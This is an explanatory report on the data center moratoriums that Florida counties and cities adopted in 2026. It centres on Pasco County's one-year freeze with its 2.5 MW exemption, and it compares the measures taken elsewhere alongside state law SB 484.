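# Florida's local data center moratoriums and Byron Donalds's opposition to a statewide one

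## What is being restricted, and who in Florida decides?

On July 14, 2026, the commissioners of Pasco County, just north of Tampa, voted unanimously to freeze building permits, rezonings and site plans for new data centers for twelve months, according to Cotey's *Pasco unanimously adopts moratorium on data centers* (2026). Data centers are buildings full of servers that run artificial intelligence (AI) and other computing. Ten days later, Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman then running for governor, said at a campaign event in Clearwater that he wanted to slow their construction but opposed a statewide moratorium, according to WUSF's *Byron Donalds opposes a statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Donalds won in November and is now governor-elect.

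A county commission decides what owners may build on land outside its cities. The governor signs or vetoes state laws, which can expand or take away that power.

### What a data center is, and how big

The Florida Senate's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), a law usually called SB 484, defines a data center as a facility that mainly contains electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. It can be a separate building, or a space inside a larger building with equipment to control the temperature and air.

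The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) describes the main parts of a data center as servers, storage and network gear; power supplies, with backups to keep the machines running; a cooling system; and locks and fire suppression. The equipment needs cooling because it gives off heat that would damage it. Many of the most effective cooling methods consume water, so arguments about data centers quickly turn to aquifers.

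Computer rooms date from the first electronic computers, and for decades each one served a single organization. Cloud computing changed that in the early 2000s, when companies began to rent computing from shared facilities, including "colocation" centers, where many customers keep equipment in the same building.

AI has made the largest data centers larger. Training a large AI model requires an enormous calculation spread across thousands of specialized chips, which developers usually want close together. The chips also run hard nearly all the time, which adds to both the power bill and the heat. The South Florida Regional Planning Council's *Data Center Resources* (2026) says that AI sites often need tens to hundreds of megawatts at one location, while ordinary data centers account for a modest share of total demand and rarely trigger major utility approvals.

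A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. Here, megawatts measure the most power a data center draws at one time. Floor area is a poor substitute because two buildings of the same size can hold very different machines. The table combines the Senate staff's rough size classes with sites from the regional council's inventory.

| Class | Typical power draw | Examples in southeast Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Under 0.15 MW | None listed with a figure this low |
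| Small | 1 to 5 MW | Flexential, Fort Lauderdale: 3 MW |
| Medium | 5 to 20 MW | Equinix MI1, Miami: 17 MW |
| Larger, up to hyperscale | Above 20 MW, reaching 1,000 MW or more | Volico, Deerfield Beach: 48 MW. Project Tango, Loxahatchee (proposed): 200 MW. Project Jarvis, Fort Pierce (proposed): 1,000 MW |

Senate staff estimated that a site drawing 20 to 100 MW around the clock uses as much electricity as 15,000 to 75,000 homes, and that a 650 MW site uses as much as 500,000. By the same ratio, a 1,000 MW campus running at full capacity would use as much as about 770,000 homes, more than the roughly 557,000 households in Orange County, which contains Orlando.

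The fight is mostly over data centers that haven't been built. Florida has more than 100 working data centers, but none of the proposed hyperscale AI sites had opened by August 2026, as Putterman noted in *Donalds says FL law will prevent electric bill hikes from data centers* (2026).

"Hyperscale" is used loosely, with sources setting the minimum anywhere from 40 to 100 MW. State law defines a "large-scale data center" as a single site with a data center and an expected monthly peak load of 50 MW or more, measured as the highest average over any 15 minutes. The law combines the loads of tenants who share a site, but not those of one company's separate sites. Any electricity customer that meets the same threshold is a "large load customer", whether or not it runs a data center. Local governments can set different thresholds in their own measures, and Pasco exempted only centers of up to 2.5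 MW.

### Land, power, water and the Legislature

A developer of a large site needs land, electricity and water, and no single office in Florida grants all of them.

Local governments control land use. The county commission decides for unincorporated areas, which are the parts of a county outside any city, and each city decides for the land within its limits. Pasco County's freeze therefore doesn't apply inside the county's cities. One of them, Zephyrhills, passed its own one-year moratorium while the county's final vote was still pending, as Tampa Bay 28 reported in *Zephyrhills City Council votes unanimously for 1-year moratorium on large-scale data centers*.

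Counties and cities exercise this control through a comprehensive plan, which is their binding long-term plan for land use, and land development regulations, which carry it out. The Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) defines these regulations as ordinances on any aspect of development, including zoning, subdivision and building construction. Existing regulations may not cover a new kind of building. Pasco's administrator told commissioners that the county's code did not "really regulate the use of data centers", according to Axios's *Pasco County weighs moratorium on AI data centers*.

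SB 484 left these local powers in place. FSU College of Law's *Local Governments Still Matter* explains that Florida has no statewide siting approval that would replace local land-use rules. A data center that has arranged its power supply may therefore still need zoning, a site plan and consistency with the comprehensive plan.

The Public Service Commission (PSC), a state body, regulates the electricity rates and service of four investor-owned companies: Florida Power & Light, Duke Energy Florida, Tampa Electric and Florida Public Utilities. Together they serve about 75 percent of the state's population, according to Putterman. Each company files tariffs, which set out the prices and terms for each class of customer, and the PSC approves or rejects them.

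Some cities, including Jacksonville, Orlando and Gainesville, have their own utilities, and rural cooperatives serve other areas. Local boards set the rates for city utilities, and boards elected by members set them for cooperatives. The PSC has a narrower role over these utilities, covering rate structure, service territories and planning for the bulk power system. Two data centers of the same size can therefore face different electricity terms if different utilities serve them. A county commission cannot change an investor-owned utility's terms, but it can refuse to let a data center use the land.

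Florida's five regional water management districts issue most consumptive use permits, which allow a user to withdraw ground or surface water up to a fixed amount. According to the Florida Senate staff analysis, the proposed use must be reasonable and beneficial, must not interfere with existing legal users, and must be consistent with the public interest. A permit can last up to 20 years. SB 484 now forbids a district to allocate water to a large-scale data center where local zoning and the comprehensive plan prohibit that use. A data center can buy water from a local utility instead of pumping its own, and if a city owns the utility, the city sets the rates.

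The Legislature has authority over all of them. Counties may pass only ordinances that are consistent with state law, so lawmakers can give local governments a power in one session and take it back in another. For example, SB 180, a 2025 hurricane-recovery law, bars local governments from adopting "more restrictive or burdensome" development rules until October 2027. Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026) cites SB 180 as the reason the county's moratorium exempts land damaged by Hurricanes Debby, Helene or Milton.

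### How a moratorium runs, from notice to expiry

A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting, reviewing or approving applications while a government writes rules. Adopting one takes time because a county normally has to pass an ordinance, which is a local law.

Palm Beach County's timeline gives a fair idea of how long a county takes to pass a moratorium. Commissioners told staff to prepare one on July 7, 2026, and voted 7–0 a week later to advertise it. State law requires a county to publish notice at least 10 days before the meeting at which it considers an ordinance (Florida Statutes, *Ordinances; enactment procedure; emergency ordinances*, 2023). Advisory boards were due to hear the proposal on August 6, and commissioners scheduled a first reading for August 27. They gave unanimous final approval on September 24 (Dorsainvil, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*,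 2026), 79 days after first instructing staff.

State law also requires two advertised public hearings before commissioners when an ordinance changes the list of uses that a zoning category permits or prohibits, according to the Florida Senate's text of the statute. At least one must start after 5 p.m. on a weekday, unless a majority of the board plus one votes otherwise. Cities follow a similar procedure. The first vote has no legal force on its own. Flagler County's commissioners unanimously approved a first reading on July 13, but the measure still needed a second reading and a final vote, according to Palm Coast Observer's *Flagler County advances 12-month data center moratorium*.

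This delay lets developers who see the notice try to file applications before the final vote. To address that, Pasco made its freeze retroactive to May 27, the day it first advertised the hearing.

Nassau County, in Florida's northeastern corner, drafted a moratorium that the South Florida Regional Planning Council circulated to its members as a sample. The draft would stop the county from accepting, reviewing, processing or approving rezonings, conditional use permits, site plans, building permits and other development approvals for data centers. It covers expansion and operation as well as new construction. It has no megawatt threshold and defines a data center to include a dedicated space within a building, so on its face it applies to facilities far below the 50 MW threshold in state law.

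Nassau's draft then assigns staff to study groundwater withdrawals, water and wastewater capacity, the electrical grid, compatible land uses, environmental effects such as noise and light, and rules adopted elsewhere. In Hernando County, Pasco's northern neighbor, the development services director said the year would give the county time to do the review itself or hire outside experts, as Safuto reported in *Hernando commission approves 365-day data center moratorium* (2026).

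After the study, staff hold workshops and recommend changes to the comprehensive plan or the land development regulations, which commissioners must adopt by ordinance. Nassau's draft moratorium ends after twelve months or when the new rules take effect, whichever comes first, and Palm Beach County's has a similar clause. Commissioners who need more time can vote for an extension. Pasco's attorney advised that a moratorium there can legally last only a year, but that the board can extend it in further increments. Some residents already want an extension. One told commissioners in June that she hoped they would be back in twelve months to set up another moratorium, according to Tampa Bay Beacons' *Data center moratorium stays on track* (2026).

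If the year ends with no extension and no new rules, the county would go back to processing applications under its old code, which has few rules written for data centers.

### Bans, denials and zoning limits

Headlines often call these pauses bans. WFLA Orlando's *3 Florida Counties Ban A.I. Data Centers In One Day* (2026) covered 12-month moratoriums that Clay, Hernando and Lake counties had advanced. *St. Johns County bans data centers for at least a year* (Hertz, 2026) also uses the word but includes the time limit.

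A permanent ban has no end date and does not depend on a study. Jackson County, in the Panhandle, considered one on June 9, when its commissioners told their attorney to replace a proposed one-year moratorium with a permanent ban on data centers, their accessory structures and affiliated businesses. Neighboring Holmes County scheduled hearings on its own ban, as reported in Washington County News' *Northwest Florida counties weigh moratoriums on large‑scale AI data centers* (2026). But Palm Beach County staff, comparing local measures for an August hearing, listed both counties as having one-year moratoriums.

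Denying a project means rejecting a single application, which a moratorium can still allow to proceed. Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026) reports that DeSoto County's commissioners approved a one-year pause on July 28 but excluded rezoning applications for an 800-plus-acre data center project that residents had protested for months.

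A moratorium is supposed to produce zoning limits, which remain in effect and allow data centers in some places under some conditions. Palm Beach County's staff have mentioned wider landscape buffers, minimum separations, sound studies and coordination with utilities as possible requirements.

### Timeline, January to December 2026

- January 9: State senator Bryan Avila files SB 484, four days after the related House bill, according to Local 10's *Florida lawmakers pass bill to regulate tech companies’ data centers* (2026).
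- May 7: Governor Ron DeSantis signs SB 484, by the Florida Senate's official bill history.
- June 23: Hernando County adopts a one-year moratorium by a vote of 4–0.
- July 14: Pasco County adopts its moratorium. New York's governor orders a statewide one the same day, as noted in FSU College of Law's *Florida in the National Landscape*.
- July 21: Democratic candidate David Jolly calls for a statewide halt in Florida, as reported in The Capitolist's *David Jolly Calls for Statewide Halt on New Data Center Construction* (2026).
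- July 24: Donalds opposes a statewide moratorium at his event in Clearwater.
- September 24: Palm Beach County gives final approval to a one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers.
- November 3: St. Johns County imposes a moratorium, and Donalds defeats Jolly in the election for governor that Commander covered in *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor* (2026).
- December 1: Orange County commissioners take up a 12-month moratorium; Schueler reported its passage the next day in *Orange County approves 12-month moratorium on data centers* (2026).

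## What did Pasco County decide in July 2026?

Pasco's commissioners barred nearly all new data centers from the county's unincorporated land for a year, planning to use that time to decide where, if anywhere, to allow them. They made a narrow exception for facilities of up to 2.5 MW. The only developer who brought a specific project to the hearings wanted 19.9 MW, so the ordinance blocked it.

### Six weeks from first vote to ordinance

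The commissioners first acted on June 2, when they voted unanimously to pursue a 12-month pause. The vote directed staff to work on an ordinance but did not restrict developers. David Engel, the county's planning and economic development director, said Commissioner Jack Mariano had contacted him from Washington nearly four months earlier to report that data centers "were the talk of the town", according to Cotey in *Pasco hits pause on data centers*. A flood of emails from residents then led the county to move faster. Mariano, who chairs the commission, still had some doubts at the June 2 vote, saying people in the private sector had told him that data centers were "not as bad as everybody's saying".

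On June 11 the Planning Commission, which advises the county commissioners on land use, heard nearly 30 speakers in Dade City and recommended the moratorium, subject to changes in its wording. On June 16 the county commissioners held the first of two required public hearings and took no vote. They adopted the ordinance at the second hearing, on July 14.

Pasco had no moratorium in force until July 14, but several June news reports described the process as further along than it was. Newborn (2026), in *A one-year moratorium is placed on data centers in Pasco County*, reported on June 12 that the county had already enacted a pause. The same story listed Zephyrhills among the places with a moratorium, ten days before the city council's final vote. WUSF corrected the story on June 23 and retitled it *A one-year moratorium may be coming for data centers in Pasco County* (2026). Tampa Bay 28's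 headline, *Pasco County commissioners vote to move forward with data center moratorium*, attributed the Planning Commission's vote to the county commissioners.

### What the county froze

*Pasco County moves closer to data center moratorium* (Vick, 2026) gives the fullest description of the ordinance, as it stood at the June 16 hearing. The draft barred the county from taking applications for data centers, large-scale data centers and other large load customers. It covered comprehensive plan amendments; rezonings, which change the uses allowed on a piece of land; site plans, which fix the layout of buildings, roads and drainage; and building permits, which allow construction to start. A large project usually needs several of these in turn, so freezing all of them stops a developer at any stage before construction.

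The draft's terms match those of SB 484. Of these, only "data center" has no minimum size in state law, so including it lets the freeze cover smaller facilities. The third category goes beyond data centers. If Pasco defines it as the state does, a factory that needs 50 MW would also have to wait.

Commissioners worried that developers could avoid the ordinance by calling a data center something else. Lisa Yeager said someone might call a project a "data hub" or a colocation facility. County Attorney Jeffrey Steinsnyder replied that a project that met the ordinance's definition could not proceed "no matter what the name". The draft exempted server and computer rooms incidental to a site's main use, so a hospital or an office could still house its own equipment.

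The freeze is retroactive to May 27, six days before the commissioners' first vote and 48 days before adoption, so developers could not have avoided it by rushing to apply after reading the hearing notice.

### How the exemption shrank to 2.5 MW

The June draft had a second exception, which later changed substantially. It would have let commissioners approve a development agreement (a contract with the developer that sets a project's terms) for a data center that was not a large load customer, if they found a public necessity for it. The data center would have had to meet conditions on water, energy, noise and other effects.

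Engel had asked for this kind of flexibility, pointing to Speros, a 775-acre research park in Land O' Lakes whose biotech operations will need some computing on site. He told the Planning Commission that the county had talked with Speros over three years about a facility that would serve only the campus, according to The Laker/Lutz News' *Pasco County leaders recommend moratorium on data centers* (2026).

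Commissioner Seth Weightman thought the exception sounded "a little loose" and doubted it would hold for twelve months. The draft opened it to any facility below 50 MW. By July 14 the limit was 10 MW, and commissioners lowered it to 2.5 MW at that day's hearing. They also added electronic waste disposal to the conditions, Cotey reported. The added condition implies that a facility under the limit still needs an agreement with the county, which commissioners can refuse.

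Cotey's account of the vote includes no reason for choosing 2.5 MW. The most likely reason is the concern about loopholes that came up throughout the June hearings, since a lower limit leaves fewer projects to argue over. Commissioners didn't need to lower the limit to stop the 19.9 MW proposal, which was already about twice the 10 MW limit.

The 2.5 MW figure that commissioners settled on is low even for an ordinary data center. By the Senate staff's ratio, it is about as much electricity as 1,900 homes use, and Flexential's 3 MW center in Fort Lauderdale would be too big. It is also an eighth of the 20 MW that Engel had described on June 11. According to Cotey's *No data centers yet*, Engel said people he had consulted considered 20 MW the limit for an acceptable local data center, because a facility of that size could use a condenser cooling system that needs less water.

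### The Double Branch proposal

David Miltenberger, the founder and chief executive of Stellaris Data Centers, wanted to build a 200,000-square-foot data center in Double Branch, a development near Interstate 75 and State Road 52, and had a contract to buy an industrial site there. He told the Planning Commission that the site had no neighbors and that the project would bring the county $3 million a year in taxes. The 19.9 MW data center would have been small compared with a hyperscale campus, but it would have used as much electricity as about 15,000 homes.

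His water estimates changed within five days. On June 11 he estimated that the building would use about 300,000 gallons of drinking water a year, and about 10 million gallons in total including reclaimed water (treated wastewater). On June 16 he said his contractor had confirmed a closed-loop system, which recirculates the same coolant. He said the building would therefore need no local water for cooling, and its restrooms would use about 200,000 gallons a year, which he compared to a coffee shop's use. Residents asked where the cooling chemicals would go, how often the operator would flush the system, and whether a small building would lead to a larger one. Tampa Bay Beacons reported that they got no answers at the hearing.

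Miltenberger said he did not want to stop the moratorium. He asked commissioners to exempt data centers below 50 MW that use less than a million gallons of water a year, or to let him build a single pilot project under close county control. He argued that Pasco should follow the state, which he said had already banned data centers of 50 MW or more. SB 484 sets special rules for data centers of that size but does not ban them.

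Miltenberger also believed that he already had the zoning. Double Branch is a master planned unit development, a district with its own list of approved uses, and he assumed that a data center would count as industrial or light industrial. Engel disagreed because the county's code doesn't list data centers as a use in any zoning district, which he took to mean that the county doesn't permit them. He told the Planning Commission that if Miltenberger applied the next day, "we would not issue permits for that project because it is a data center".

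If Engel was right, Pasco was already refusing data centers before the moratorium. But because the code never mentioned them, Miltenberger could argue that they belonged in a broader category it did allow. The ordinance ruled out that argument for a year. It also stopped owners from applying to rezone land or amend the comprehensive plan, which they could otherwise have done even if Engel was right. After the July vote, Engel said the Double Branch proposal "is inside this moratorium and cannot proceed".

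June reports that Pasco had no data centers on the way are hard to reconcile with Miltenberger's plan. Cotey wrote after the June 11 hearing that no large data center was seeking approval or "in the development pipeline", but described the plan in the same article. Miltenberger had spent three months negotiating for the site and had brought a rendering of the building. Engel said, more carefully, that the county had "no active application", only inquiries, including one about a business park that may have been Miltenberger's. That seems correct, since Engel was still speaking of a Double Branch application as something that might arrive. There may have been other interest too, since Angela Rene Camenzuli said at the July hearing that someone had recently pressed her family to sell their 100-acre farm for an AI data center.

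### Requests for a longer pause

Camenzuli asked for a moratorium of three to five years, to hold off buyers like the one who had approached her. Cindy Skarda of San Antonio, a small city in the county, said "maybe we need a permanent ban". Jeff Roberts, a retired portfolio manager for U.S. Central Command, said the worldwide rush for AI sites could take three to five years to settle, and that Pasco should wait until then.

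Steinsnyder had told commissioners in June that the law generally permits moratoriums of a reasonable length, but that a permanent ban could weaken the county's legal position. He also advised that a moratorium can run for only a year at a time, so residents who want three years would have to persuade commissioners to keep extending it.

Other speakers asked for conditions on any future data centers. David Hammond of Wesley Chapel wanted them in an industrial center far from homes, surrounded by hundreds of acres of mature trees, with their own clean power and without drawing on the aquifer. He said developers' need for land, power and water "means that the county holds the cards". Marilyn Holleran, of the Democratic Environmental Caucus of Florida, asked for renewable energy, a climate impact assessment and annual public carbon reports. Doris Carroll, a registered nurse, wanted a formal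 health impact assessment before any approval.

### What staff must study

Staff gave the Planning Commission four subjects for the year:

- whether data centers are compatible with the land uses around them
- their effects on electricity demand, water, wastewater capacity, noise and light
- how well the best practices of other jurisdictions have worked
- whether data centers are appropriate in Pasco at all, and what definitions and standards the county would need to regulate or prohibit them

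Engel said staff would then draft an ordinance "to regulate and/or prohibit" data centers, so a ban remained possible. But Pasco County's *Scope of Work* (2026) for its consultant describes the purpose of the research as developing standards to regulate data centers as a use, which suggests regulation rather than a ban.

The consultant's first task was to supply three to five peer-reviewed articles, where possible, on each of 13 topics, or about 40 to 65 articles, by July 31, 2026. The topics include power sources, cooling, fire hazards, electronic waste, property values, tax revenue, employment and, as Carroll would have wanted, public health. Climate and flooding are not separate topics, although Holleran had raised climate and another resident had called for a flood study, according to FOX 13's *Pasco County data centers*. The county also asked for articles published "no less than 10 years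 ago", but presumably meant no more than 10 years ago, because the literal wording would rule out all research on the current generation of AI data centers.

County staff write the main report, and the consultant checks it. The outline, Pasco County's *Data Centers Report* (2026), includes interviews or other input from three electricity providers, the regional water agencies and the county's economic development council. It also calls for case studies of three counties each in Florida and nine other places, including Virginia, Arizona and Maine. Staff are to look for both successful and failed practices.

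The consultant had until September 30 to comment on two drafts of the report, and has until May 31, 2027 to deliver a summary of findings and attend four public meetings. If the twelve-month moratorium runs from the July vote, commissioners would have about six weeks after that deadline to adopt new rules, about as long as they took to adopt the moratorium, which was much simpler. If it runs from May 27, it would expire four days before the deadline. Staff can draft rules while the consultant is still working, but an extension looks fairly likely. Pasco does not appear to have published any draft rules by early December 2026.

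### Zephyrhills

The county held its hearings in Dade City and New Port Richey, two cities where its moratorium does not apply. On June 22, three weeks before the county's vote, the city council of Zephyrhills, in southeast Pasco, unanimously gave final approval to the city's own moratorium.

Council President Steven Spina focused more on legal risk than the county's commissioners had. He wanted the council to have all the facts before it decided on land use and property rights, so that "if somebody sues us about something, we're able to defend ourselves", Tampa Bay 28 reported. Some residents there also wanted a permanent ban.

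The city's moratorium covers "large-scale" data centers. If Zephyrhills defines that term as state law does, the moratorium applies to projects of 50 MW or more and would not cover a 19.9 MW project like Miltenberger's. He would still need the city's ordinary zoning approvals.

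## Which other Florida communities have restricted data centers, and how do their rules differ?

By December 2, 2026, at least 17 of Florida's 67 counties, including Pasco, had adopted a moratorium or a ban on data centers. Most chose a one-year moratorium, but the measures differ in which data centers they cover. For example, a developer can apply to build a 20 MW data center in Palm Beach County but not in Clay County.

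### The spread from May to December

Citrus County, on the Gulf coast north of Hernando County, appears to have been first. Its commissioners voted 5–0 for a one-year moratorium on May 26, according to the advocacy site floridadc.pages.dev (2026). A developer had recently announced a project there. Some residents told commissioners they could be voted out at the next election if they approved a data center, according to Costeines's *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons*.

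Nassau County adopted a one-year moratorium in early June, and Clay and Hernando counties adopted theirs on June 23. Lake County advanced one the same day, the Tampa Bay radio station WFLA reported. A Hernando planner said Pasco had asked for help with its draft, according to Safuto. Clay County's ordinance (2026) requires staff to study nearly the same topics as Nassau's draft, in the same order, including the effect on "coastal ecosystems", although Clay, unlike Nassau, has no ocean coastline.

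Some counties in the Panhandle, Florida's northwestern strip, wanted permanent bans. In late May, Walton County's commissioners told staff to draft one as an emergency ordinance, although no developer had proposed a data center there. Commissioner Danny Glidewell wanted to act before state laws taking effect in July could limit local control, according to Foster Folly News' *Panhandle Florida Counties Push Back* (2026). In the adopted ordinance, commissioners instead cited SB 484 as their authority for the ban. They feared that the Legislature might later withdraw that authority and wanted a ban in place first. The ban has no end date and allows no variances (exceptions for individual properties).

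Sarasota County's commissioners voted on July 8 to stop accepting, reviewing or approving proposals for data centers of 50 MW or more until at least July 2027. A company called XF Group had asked about building one there, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *Sarasota County blocks hyperscale data centers for at least one year* (2026). Two commissioners, including Joe Neunder, said they would look for a way to make the ban permanent.

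In mid-July, the city council of Pensacola, in the far western Panhandle, passed a one-year pause on large-scale data centers. Neighboring Santa Rosa County adopted a 12-month pause on July 23 (McKeon, *Escambia and Santa Rosa Counties ban data centers*, 2026). Its commissioners had voted 3–1 to draft the pause a month earlier, with their chairman absent (WUWF, *Santa Rosa to develop a 12-month moratorium on data centers*, 2026). DeSoto County, inland from Sarasota, adopted a moratorium on July 28.

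Flagler County's commissioners unanimously gave final approval to a one-year moratorium on August 3 (Palm Coast Observer, *Flagler County approves one-year data center moratorium*, 2026). In Lakeland, where Newborn had noted a data center proposal in June, city commissioners split 4–3 in August over a measure of their own. Hillsborough County's commissioners asked staff that month to draft a moratorium that would be delayed until October 2027 or the expiry of SB 180 (Hillsborough County, 2026).

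Several of the state's larger counties adopted their moratoriums later. Palm Beach County did so on September 24. Leon County, home to the state capital, Tallahassee, began work on an 18-month moratorium on July 14, according to WFSU's *Leon commissioners to pursue data center moratorium, block Flock camera grant funding* (2026). Its commissioners unanimously approved the measure on October 13, according to Harter's *Leon County commissioners approve data center moratorium* (2026). Tallahassee's city commission had rejected a similar motion, according to local television station WTXL.

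St. Johns County's commissioners voted unanimously on November 3 for a moratorium that expires on October 31, 2027. Orange County was already planning one in mid-September (Pedersen, 2026, *Orange County plans a moratorium on AI data centers*), but its commissioners did not approve it until December 1.

In early September, North Port was considering an 18-month moratorium while it reviewed an application for a data center with several buildings, according to Kuizon's *North Port considers 18-month moratorium on data centers* (2026). North Port is in Sarasota County, but the county does not control land use inside the city.

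Some of these governments were responding to a particular project, but others had no project before them. In St. Johns, Commissioner Ann Taylor worried that if neighboring counties kept data centers out, "we become the path of least resistance", as Hertz reported. Commissioner Christian Whitehurst doubted that developers would choose St. Johns. He was willing to support a pause even if it only made "some people feel good", but he wanted the county's eventual policy to be based on facts, according to Jacksonville Today's *St. Johns County is latest to consider moratorium on data centers* (2026).

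Taylor's argument gives each county a reason to adopt a moratorium when its neighbors do, even if it has no data center applications. This makes it hard to judge how many projects the moratoriums have stopped, since a county can adopt one without ever having attracted a developer.

### Restrictions without a moratorium

Some counties interpret their existing rules as excluding data centers. Alachua County, which contains Gainesville, does not list large-scale data centers as a use in any zoning district. Its code sometimes allows an unlisted use that resembles a listed one, but county officials say large-scale data centers differ too much from the listed uses in size, intensity, operating hours, traffic and demand for public services. To build one, a developer would need the county to change both its comprehensive plan and its land development code.

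Pasco's planning director made a similar argument about the Double Branch proposal, and so did the planning and zoning official of Charlotte County, on the southwest coast. But Charlotte's commissioners were less comfortable relying on it. The official and the county attorney told them at a June workshop that a developer could appeal the interpretation to the county's Board of Zoning Appeals and then in court. Commissioners worried that an appeal would leave them out of the decision, according to Charlotte County (2026). A moratorium or an explicit prohibition avoids that problem because the commissioners write the rule themselves.

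On July 23, commissioners in Escambia County, which surrounds Pensacola, unanimously passed a resolution declaring that the county's land development code does not permit data centers. "Not permitted means that they're banned," Commissioner Lumon May said. McKeon's headline also called this a ban, but the resolution states how commissioners interpret the existing code and does not add a new prohibition.

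Okaloosa County, between Santa Rosa and Walton, decided to write rules without imposing a moratorium. Its commissioners unanimously gave staff 60 days to develop a full set of regulations, according to Get The Coast's *Okaloosa County to begin developing a regulatory framework for data centers*. They discussed how to regulate data centers before an application arrived, not whether to keep them out. The deadline is much shorter than the year most other counties have allowed themselves, but a developer could still apply in the meantime.

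### Comparing the rules

The table draws on a comparison of local measures that Palm Beach County staff prepared for an August 6 hearing, along with later votes and the ordinances. For the last five counties, the staff comparison shows only that a measure was in place by early August. A dash means that a term is unclear from the staff comparison, ordinances and news reports.

| County | Adopted in 2026 | Length | Data centers covered | Applications already filed |
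|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus | May 26 | 1 year | Any size | — |
| Nassau | Early June | 1 year | Any size | Draft stops review and approval |
| Clay | June 23 | 1 year | Any size | — |
| Hernando | June 23 | 1 year | "Large-scale" | — |
| Sarasota | July 8 | At least 1 year | 50 MW or more | Review and approval stop |
| Pasco | July 14 | 1 year | Above 2.5 MW | Freeze is retroactive to May 27 |
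| DeSoto | July 28 | 1 year | — | A major pending project is exempt |
| Palm Beach | September 24 | 1 year | 50 MW or more | Exempt if staff had found them complete |
| Leon | October 13 | 18 months | 50 MW or more | — |
| St. Johns | November 3 | Until October 31, 2027 | "Large-scale" | — |
| Orange | December 1 | 1 year | No threshold reported | Draft exempts approved projects |
| Bay | By August | 6 months | 5 MW threshold | — |
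| Holmes | By August | 1 year | 50 MW threshold | — |
| Jackson | By August | 1 year or permanent | Any size | — |
| Miami-Dade | By August | Until new rules pass | Any size | — |
| Walton | By August | Permanent | Any size | — |

The Walton entry differs from the comparison by Palm Beach's staff, which lists a one-year moratorium with a 50 MW threshold. Walton's ordinance permanently prohibits "Large Load Customers, specifically including all Data Centers", and uses the state's definitions of both terms. Since the state's definition of a data center has no minimum size, the word "all" suggests that Walton bans small ones too. A developer could argue that the ordinance covers only data centers that are also large load customers, and the staff may have read it that way.

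Clay, Nassau and Citrus would freeze a 20 MW data center because their measures have no minimum size. Pasco and Bay counties would freeze it too, since it is eight times Pasco's threshold and four times Bay's. The freeze in Bay County, which contains Panama City, lasts only six months.

In Sarasota, Palm Beach, Holmes and Leon, the same project would fall below the threshold. The developer could apply for the usual approvals, and the county would have to judge the application under its existing code, which may not mention data centers. In Walton, the developer would probably face a permanent ban.

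A 50 MW threshold also gives developers a reason to propose slightly smaller projects. Palm Beach County commissioners rejected Project Tango's application in July, but its developers could return with a smaller facility during the moratorium, according to WJNO's *Palm Beach County Commission Gives Final Approval To One-Year Moratorium* (2026). Splitting a large project into smaller pieces is harder because the county adds up electricity use across an entire site instead of counting each parcel separately, as Brutus explained in *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt on massive artificial intelligence data centers* (2026). Three 20 MW buildings on one site would count as 60 MW and fall under the moratorium.

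In Escambia, residents spoke against a draft that would have banned only data centers of 50 MW or more. One of them, Brandy Johnson, asked for "protection from all data centers, even the smaller ones", McKeon reported.

Palm Beach County's staff chose 50 MW to match the state's definition. They argued that this let the county act without conflicting with SB 180, because SB 484 expressly recognizes local authority over customers of that size. Counties that freeze smaller data centers cannot rely on that argument in the same way.

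The rules also differ on pending applications. Palm Beach County freezes them unless staff had already found them "sufficient", meaning complete enough to review. Those applications can continue under the older rules, although the county may add conditions to protect health and safety. Orange County's draft exempted data centers that the county had already approved, including one under construction in Eatonville, according to WFTV's *New data center applications face possible 12-month delay in Orange County* (2026). The draft would also have suspended processing and review, apparently putting undecided applications on hold.

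Madison County, in rural north Florida, considered stricter terms. Its draft, from a July 8 agenda posted by the environmental group WWALS (2026), would expressly freeze applications filed before the ordinance took effect. Owners could ask for relief at a public hearing, for instance if a thorough review of alternatives showed that the pause left them completely unable to earn the return they reasonably expected when they invested. Commissioners could grant all, part or none of the request. The draft would also require applicants for other county approvals to disclose any plan to build a data center, which would make it harder to start one under another name.

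### Counting the measures

Published counts differ partly because some include places that were still considering a moratorium. Newborn's June count of eight counties included Pasco and Hernando before their final votes. WUSF's corrected version referred to places that were "considering or have imposed" moratoriums. Pasco's staff counted 25 other counties and two cities, including places still considering a pause.

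In a July 14 memo posted by Putnam County (2026), a candidate for the county commission counted "more than a dozen counties", separating those that had enacted a measure from those that had advanced or were considering one. By late August, WGCU's *Hendry expected to halt data center proposals until it updates code* (2026) reported that a dozen local governments were "hitting the pause button". That matches the ten counties and two cities whose temporary moratoriums can be dated to before then, although WGCU may have used a different list. Hendry County, in the state's southern interior, was expected to join them.

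Reports of individual votes are often premature as well. WUSF's *Data centers in Jackson County are officially banned* (2026) appeared on June 11, twelve days before the scheduled hearing on the ban. Suncoast Searchlight reported on July 8 that DeSoto had approved a moratorium that week, but according to the same article, DeSoto's planning commission had only recommended one. Palm Beach's staff listed Leon as having adopted a moratorium more than two months before Leon's final vote.

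The total of 17 counties counts only final measures, whether temporary or permanent:

- Fifteen counties have adopted temporary moratoriums: Citrus, Clay, DeSoto, Flagler, Hernando, Lake, Leon, Nassau, Orange, Palm Beach, Pasco, St. Johns, Santa Rosa, Sarasota and Volusia. Hertz described Volusia's measure as a ban, but used the same word for the moratoriums in Flagler and Lake.
- Walton has a permanent ban. Jackson has either a ban or a one-year moratorium, depending on whether WFLA or Palm Beach's staff described it correctly.

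Bay, Holmes and Miami-Dade would bring the total to 20, but the evidence that they adopted anything comes from Palm Beach's staff comparison, which was wrong about Leon's status and Walton's terms. Bay's commissioners passed a resolution in June telling staff to prepare rules and a possible moratorium, according to Bay County Coastal's *County Commission Takes Vote on Resolution Concerning Data Centers*, so it is plausible that Bay adopted a measure later. Holmes had scheduled July hearings on a permanent ban, so its measure may not be the one-year moratorium in the table.

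Wakulla County, south of Tallahassee, is another doubtful case. WFLA reported on June 24 that the county had passed a permanent ban earlier that month. But WTXL reported that commissioners had voted in June only to have staff draft an ordinance, with public hearings to follow. The total leaves out Wakulla, Escambia's resolution, and the existing zoning rules in Alachua and Charlotte.

At least two cities, Zephyrhills and Pensacola, have also adopted moratoriums. City measures are easier to miss than county ones, so the true number may well be higher.

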